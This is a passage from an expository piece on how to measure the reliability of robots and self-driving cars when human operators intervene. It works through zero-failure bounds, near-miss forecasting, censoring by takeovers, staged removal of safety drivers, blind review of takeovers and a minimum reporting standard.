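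A 99.4 percent success rate over 850 napkins means about five failures. That can be consistent with no interventions if the robot put the bad napkins aside or carried on. It would be useful to know what happened to those napkins, and whether bringing new napkins or taking away full bins counted as an intervention.

A single 24-hour run without an intervention is also limited evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, it is compatible with a true rate of one intervention every eight hours. The evidence is weaker still if the run is the best of several. A robot that needs help once a day on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through a day without it, so a company that tries five times has a 90 percent chance of at least one such run. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that DYNA-1 progressed from frequent human help to eight hours alone and then to 24, so there were evidently earlier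 runs. According to heise online, the robots work up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. A few months of complete records from those sites would be better evidence than a single day in Dyna's own test.

On 2 and 3 November 2026, AgiBot livestreamed six humanoids working for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. They completed 1,730 tasks, 683 of which were greetings to customers. Two of the six robots failed the assessment, including a cleaning robot that found a full bin, left its route and ended up outside the store. Publishing such failures makes the test more credible, but TechSpot notes that it is unclear whether any robot needed charging, maintenance or human help. Viewers of a livestream can see someone walk up to a robot but not someone operating it remotely.

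*Habilis-β* reports the average time between interventions, which is more informative than a claim of zero interventions but can mislead. In the paper's simulated tests, a policy called GR00T N1.5 succeeded in only 0.5 percent of attempts and still averaged 20.4 seconds between interventions. The time limits for the three tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so a robot that did nothing would have averaged 20 seconds. The measure can also make faster robots look worse. When the researchers sped up their own policy, its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8 to 78.5 percent, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds because it made more attempts per hour. Companies should therefore report interventions per task as well as per hour.

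An outsider could check a claim of unaided operation if the company published:

- a definition of intervention that says whether it includes remote commands, restarts, maintenance and restocking
- every run it attempted, including the ones it abandoned
- uncut video with a visible clock, and the robot's own log of stops and remote commands
- the number of attempts and what happened after each failure

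Independent testing would also help. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes a network of test sites with standard hardware and shared procedures, where dedicated operators repeat trials to check the results. It cites demonstrations by companies including Dyna and says that establishing the reliability of such models in real-world conditions "remains a fundamental challenge".

### When stopping early is fair

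Evaluators still have good reason to stop a robot before it crashes. Repairs cost money and can delay an experiment by weeks, and a broken gripper ends the test for every policy still waiting. Letting an arm drive its wrist into a table would also add little to a comparison of success rates.

*EndoRSI* and the PhAIL benchmark for robot arms count a stopped trial as a failure. This is fair when the policy has to finish the task safely on its own, because it has not done so when the operator steps in. Counting stops as failures also removes the temptation to stop bad trials and leave them out of the results. *EndoRSI*'s overall success rate was 60 percent, and dropping its three emergency stops would have raised it to 62 percent. The effect would be much larger in an experiment where operators stopped a third of the trials.

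Counting stops as failures works best if the evaluator decides in advance what justifies a stop and does not know which policy is running. Suppose two policies would each succeed in 40 of 50 trials, but the evaluator distrusts the newer one and stops 5 of its attempts that would have succeeded. The newer policy then scores 70 percent and the older one 80 percent. If the evaluator can't tell them apart, needless stops should lower both scores about equally, and the comparison stays fair.

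Counting a stop as a failure still doesn't record how severe the failure would have been. The evaluator can preserve some of this information by noting what the robot was about to hit and getting its speed from the robot's log.

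## Trial designs that leave fewer outcomes hidden

Recording what a robot was about to hit makes a stopped trial easier to interpret. Testers can also design trials so that fewer stops need interpreting, or so that each stop comes with evidence about how the trial would have ended. These designs take time and money, but without them even a supervised record with no failures proves very little about how the robot would perform unsupervised.

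### What a clean supervised record proves

If crashes happen at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. A fleet with no crashes in n miles therefore has a 95 percent upper limit on its crash rate of about 3/n, or about 3 per million miles if it has driven a million miles.

That limit describes the car and its operator together. If operators catch a share s of the failures, crashes happen only at the rate λ(1 − s), so the upper limit on the underlying failure rate is

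3 / (n(1 − s)).

| Share of failures that operators catch | Upper limit after one million clean miles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 per million miles |
| 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 95% | 60 |
| 99% | 300 |

The limit gets worse as the operators get better, because a superb operator could produce a clean record with almost any car.

To use the formula, a company needs evidence that its operators miss some failures. Suppose they catch 57 of 60 injected faults, or 95 percent. With only three misses, the true share they miss could be as low as 1.4 percent, which would raise the upper limit from 60 to about 220 per million miles. If they catch all 60, the true share could be zero, so the clean record sets no upper limit.

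Testing a safeguard only a few times leaves the same problem. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a safeguard that disengages a machine-learning perception system and passes if it works at least 8 times in 10 operations. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 49 to 96 percent. For the million-mile fleet, that range would put the upper limit between 6 and 82 per million miles, and a cautious analyst would have to use 82.

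A complete takeover log can sometimes do better, but only when takeovers are rare. If the fleet had no crashes and only 20 takeovers, and each takeover prevented at most one crash, the car had at most 20 failures in the million miles. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 29 per million miles, however skilled the operators were.

Even without operators, showing that automated cars rarely kill anyone takes years of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles,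 or 400 years for the same fleet.

The 275 million miles are enough only if no operator prevented a death. If operators caught 95 percent of the failures that would have killed someone, the fleet would need 5.5 billion supervised miles, which would take 250 years. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet would need about 4 million injury-free miles without operators, or 78 million with operators who caught 95 percent of the failures that would have injured someone.

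Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, so a company can now cover such distances. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle doesn't change, and Waymo used many software versions over those miles.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Before a car is tested on the road, engineers have already run simulations and checked parts of the design. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test miles. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete starting distribution, and when a test has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of that distribution.

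Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The analyst states only what the evidence can support, and the method then finds the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that statement. Zhao and colleagues start from a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε per mile. To claim that the rate is below some looser limit p, the worst case places the remaining probability just above p. After n miles without a death, the analyst's confidence in the claim is at least

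θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(p − ε)n)).

In their example, p is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of it. An analyst who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An analyst who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

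The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, and 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It should not come from a supervised test with no recorded failures, because the operators may have prevented them. Operators also reduce the evidence that each mile provides. If they catch 95 percent of failures, n in the formula becomes 0.05n, and the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.4 billion.

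Evidence also loses value when the software changes. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the analyst is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the analyst is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The requirement can rise because the analyst had strong direct confidence in the old version's design, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse.

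### Forecasting crashes from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a test produces more of them to analyse. Researchers often measure them by time-to-collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses alone doesn't give the chance of a crash. Researchers can estimate that chance from near misses using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa, 2004) was an early proposal to use this theory for road safety.

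One common version has four steps:

1. Record the minimum time-to-collision in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters that fall below a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and calculate how far below it each one falls. Call this distance y.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the share of near misses that go further than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out.
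4. Set y = u, which means contact, and multiply the resulting share by the number of near misses.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, checked such crash forecasts against police-reported crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five separate hours of traffic at each junction, using a model trained on recordings of real drivers. All five forecasts fell within the 95 percent intervals around the actual crash rates when they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, but only three did when they pooled the hours before fitting.

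This is modest support. The junctions had only 17 crashes in total in three years, so the intervals were wide. At one junction with one crash a year, any forecast from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct. Pooling changed the forecast for that kind of junction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. The near misses were also simulated. Forecasts based on counting the simulator's own crashes were much worse, ranging from 0 to 47,304 a year.

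Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, estimated collision frequency from near misses in a 250,000 km field test and found the estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Åsljung (2017) explains in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* that the data came from human drivers. Supervised tests of automated cars differ because a safety operator who brakes at the last moment ends the observation, whereas a human driver's braking is part of the performance under study.

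Takeovers therefore remove the closest near misses, the ones the forecast depends on most. Suppose a fleet without operators would have 1,000 near misses with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that y, the amount by which time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds, follows an exponential curve with an average of 0.3 seconds, the simplest case of the generalised Pareto distribution. The share that reaches contact is e^(−1.5/0.3), or 0.67 percent, which gives 6.7 collisions. If operators take over whenever time-to-collision drops to 0.8 seconds, and always prevent the collision, they will take over in 97 of the 1,000 near misses.

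| How the analyst treats the 97 takeovers | Forecast collisions |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 1.1 |
| Enters 0.8 seconds as their true minimum | 3.9 |
| Treats them as censored at 0.8 seconds | 6.7 |

An analyst who drops the takeovers and estimates the shape of the tail from the remaining data will probably forecast no collisions, because those data seem to stop well short of contact.

Treating the takeovers as censored gives the right answer here only because the operators reacted solely to time-to-collision. Real operators may take over sooner if the car shows no sign of braking, and those encounters are the most likely to end in contact. The censoring is then informative, and the forecast will be too low again. Even in the ideal case, the analyst has no data between 0.8 seconds and contact and has to rely on the fitted curve there.

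Takeovers censor even the near-miss measures that work best for forecasting. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) found that these are measures tied to the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable. One is the brake threat number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking it has available. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) used it on field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. But a competent operator takes over before a collision becomes unavoidable, so takeovers remove the most extreme values from the data. Near-miss forecasts are more trustworthy for driverless cars, or for supervised tests in which operators let most near misses finish.

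### Letting failures finish

The simplest way to learn how a failure ends is to let it finish where the robot can hit only a dummy or something cheap. A laboratory can replace glasses with plastic cups, put foam on the table edge and keep people out of reach. The operator then has no reason to press the stop button unless the robot is about to damage itself.

A laboratory can also use such a setting to measure q, the share of interventions that would have ended in failure. The operator presses a button to stop the robot as usual, but in a random half of cases the software records the press and lets the robot continue. A separate emergency stop always works. Because the software chooses at random, the trials that continue are a fair sample of all the trials the operator wanted to stop. Suppose the operator of the 200-trial robot arm presses the button 40 times, the arm continues in 20 of those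 trials, and it fails in 8 of them. The estimate of q is then 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 64 percent. This puts the failure rate between about 9 and 18 percent, compared with the range of 5 to 25 percent calculated from the original log.

Testing with dummies and replaceable objects breaks equipment, which takes time and money to replace, and testing a car also requires hiring a track. Some bias remains because the setting is artificial. An operator may press the button later when only a plastic cup is at risk, and a dummy pedestrian does not step back. A track also contains only the situations that someone thought to stage.

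Zhao, Jin and colleagues used part of this design when they let robot arms go off course during training, as did Thatcham Research when it restaged the Tempe crash with a dummy. Neither group randomly chose which interventions took effect.

### Raising speed caps in steps

A laboratory that cannot start at full speed can raise the speed cap gradually and count failures at each step. For example, a robot arm could perform 1,000 tasks under each of four caps.

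| Speed cap | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 2 |
| 0.50 m/s | 3 |
| 0.75 m/s | 5 |
| 1.00 m/s | 8 |

At 1.5 m/s, a straight line fitted to these rates predicts 11.5 failures per 1,000 tasks, and an exponential curve predicts 20. Both fit the data acceptably because there are so few failures. At 1.25 m/s the predictions are much closer, at 9.5 and 12.7, so the laboratory risks less by raising the speed one step at a time. It should write down its prediction before each step and stop if the result is clearly worse than predicted. The main drawback of this design is that telling 9.5 from 12.7 reliably would take many thousands of tasks.

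Failure-free results at one step provide only part of the evidence needed at the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far failure-free tests in one setting can replace tests in another. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting were equivalent to about 120 in the new one. That was a favourable case, because the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios and the analyst was 90 percent confident that the vehicle would be no less safe there. A higher speed is a harder setting, so results from a lower speed should count for less.

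The remaining bias comes from failures that give no warning. If an object slips out of the gripper only above 1.4 m/s, the trend at lower speeds will not reflect those slips. Severity also needs separate measurements. The German Aerospace Center measured it in crash tests that raised an arm's speed in steps, but those tests could not show how often the arm would fail.

### Moving the operator out in stages

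The safety driver hides more outcomes than any other protection in a car. A company can move that person to the passenger seat with a stop button, then to a remote monitoring room, and finally stop monitoring individual cars. Each step should lower the share of failures that people catch, so more failures appear in the record.

It is hard to decide how far to drive at each stage before reviewing the results. The fleet with a million clean supervised miles and operators who catch 95 percent of failures could have an underlying rate as high as 60 failures per million miles. At that rate, the company could plan only about 1,800 driverless miles if it wanted to keep the chance of a crash below 10 percent.

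Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how prior confidence can justify a longer stage. They start from a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If a faulty system would have a mishap with probability q on each demand, such as a trip or a mile, the chance of T₂ further demands without a mishap, after T₁ without one, is

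[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T₁ + T₂)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T₁].

Nobody knows q (which here is not the share of interventions), so the calculation uses the value that makes this chance lowest. The result sets a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that the past record supports. With P at 80 percent and a required confidence of 90 percent, the horizon is three times the amount of past operation.

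In their example, one car drives for a month without a mishap, which supports three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. The total is then 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. They accept this calculation for road cars only early in their operation, because nobody can be confident that a car has no dangerous faults. At best, its faults are so rare that they hardly matter over a short test.

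Supervision sharply shortens the horizon. If operators catch 95 percent of failures, a million supervised miles count as only 50,000. The horizon is three times that, or 150,000 driverless miles, whereas ignoring the operators would give 3 million. Even 150,000 is far more than 1,800, but nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed 80 percent. A company that can't justify that assumption has no good reason to drive the extra miles.

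Before each stage, the company should set a stopping rule that specifies the distance at which it will review the results and which events will make it bring the operator back. A rule based only on crashes would respond slowly. Åsljung's 2022 thesis proposes a fleet monitor that forecasts collisions from near misses. In a hypothetical development case, the monitor greatly reduced the risk from releasing unsafe software, compared with waiting for actual events. The rule should also cover stalls and traffic violations.

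Staged removal puts the public at risk, though they have not agreed to take part. Some bias remains because software usually changes between stages and remote staff still rescue stuck cars. Tesla followed roughly this sequence in Austin, but outsiders had to estimate the mileage for its first stage.

### Judging takeovers blind

Some takeovers will always remain, and people can review them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend choosing a rule in advance for judging these takeovers and applying it independently of the system that intervened.

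For takeovers, this means cutting each video at the moment the operator acts. Each reviewer then judges whether the car would have failed, without seeing what followed, the operator's explanation or any simulation results, and without knowing which software version was driving.

The company should mix in clips of uninterrupted events, cut at a similar moment, because it knows how those ended. Suppose reviewers recognise 80 percent of the failures in these clips and correctly clear 80 percent of the harmless events. If they judge that 45 percent of the takeovers prevented a failure, the corrected share is

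q = (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 42 percent.

For the robot arm's 40 interventions, that would be about 17 prevented failures, close to the true 16.

The main burden is reviewers' time. Waymo's 2019 testing around Phoenix produced more than 27,000 disengagements. If three people spent two minutes each on every one, the review would take 2,700 hours, so reviewers would have to work from a random sample for a large fleet. The correction also depends on reviewers judging takeovers as accurately as the uninterrupted clips, which probably show milder events. The video may also not show what made the operator act.

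The closest documented use is the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large US field test of warning systems in connected cars. According to Salako and Muhammad, it recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts then sorted the warnings into valid and false, and looked for warnings the system should have given but did not. The blinding is closer to Kress-Gazit and colleagues' advice that evaluators should not know which robot policy is running.

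### A minimum report

None of these designs helps outsiders if the company publishes only a success rate or a number of miles. The table lists the minimum a report should contain, with the robot arm as an example. In this example, the laboratory started 205 trials and excluded 5 because a camera failed.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 205 trials started; 175 units of running time in the 200 that counted |
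| Every intervention, with its time and reason | 40 stops, each with a time stamp, the operator's reason and the arm's speed |
| Operator | An anonymous code for the person on duty in each trial |
| Caps in force | Speed limit of 0.25 m/s; no force limit |
| Excluded trials | 5, all with camera faults, with the recordings kept |
| Simulated outcomes, with uncertainty | 16 of the 40 stopped trials would have failed; plausible range 10 to 24 |
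| Lower and upper failure rates | 4.9% and 26.8% |

The lower rate counts only the 10 failures that happened, out of 205 trials. The upper rate also counts all 40 interventions and all 5 excluded trials as failures. The simulations suggest a rate of 13 percent among the 200 trials that were not excluded, with a range from 10 to 17 percent. A reader who distrusts the simulator can ignore that estimate and still use the lower and upper rates.

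Readers can use the operator codes to check whether an apparent improvement began on the day a new operator started, and the list of speed caps to see which speeds the result covers. A report on a car should also give miles by type of road and software version, and state who could intervene and from where.

Trial logs need to record the reason for each intervention in detail. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log records only that a safety monitor failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A few summary numbers are not enough either. In an example log they invented, a monitor intervenes when an object is 23.1 metres away and closing at 7.5 m/s, and again when one is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3 m/s. The first intervention proves necessary and the second needless, but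 the time-to-collision is 3.1 seconds in both cases, so a reader would need the sensor recordings to tell them apart.
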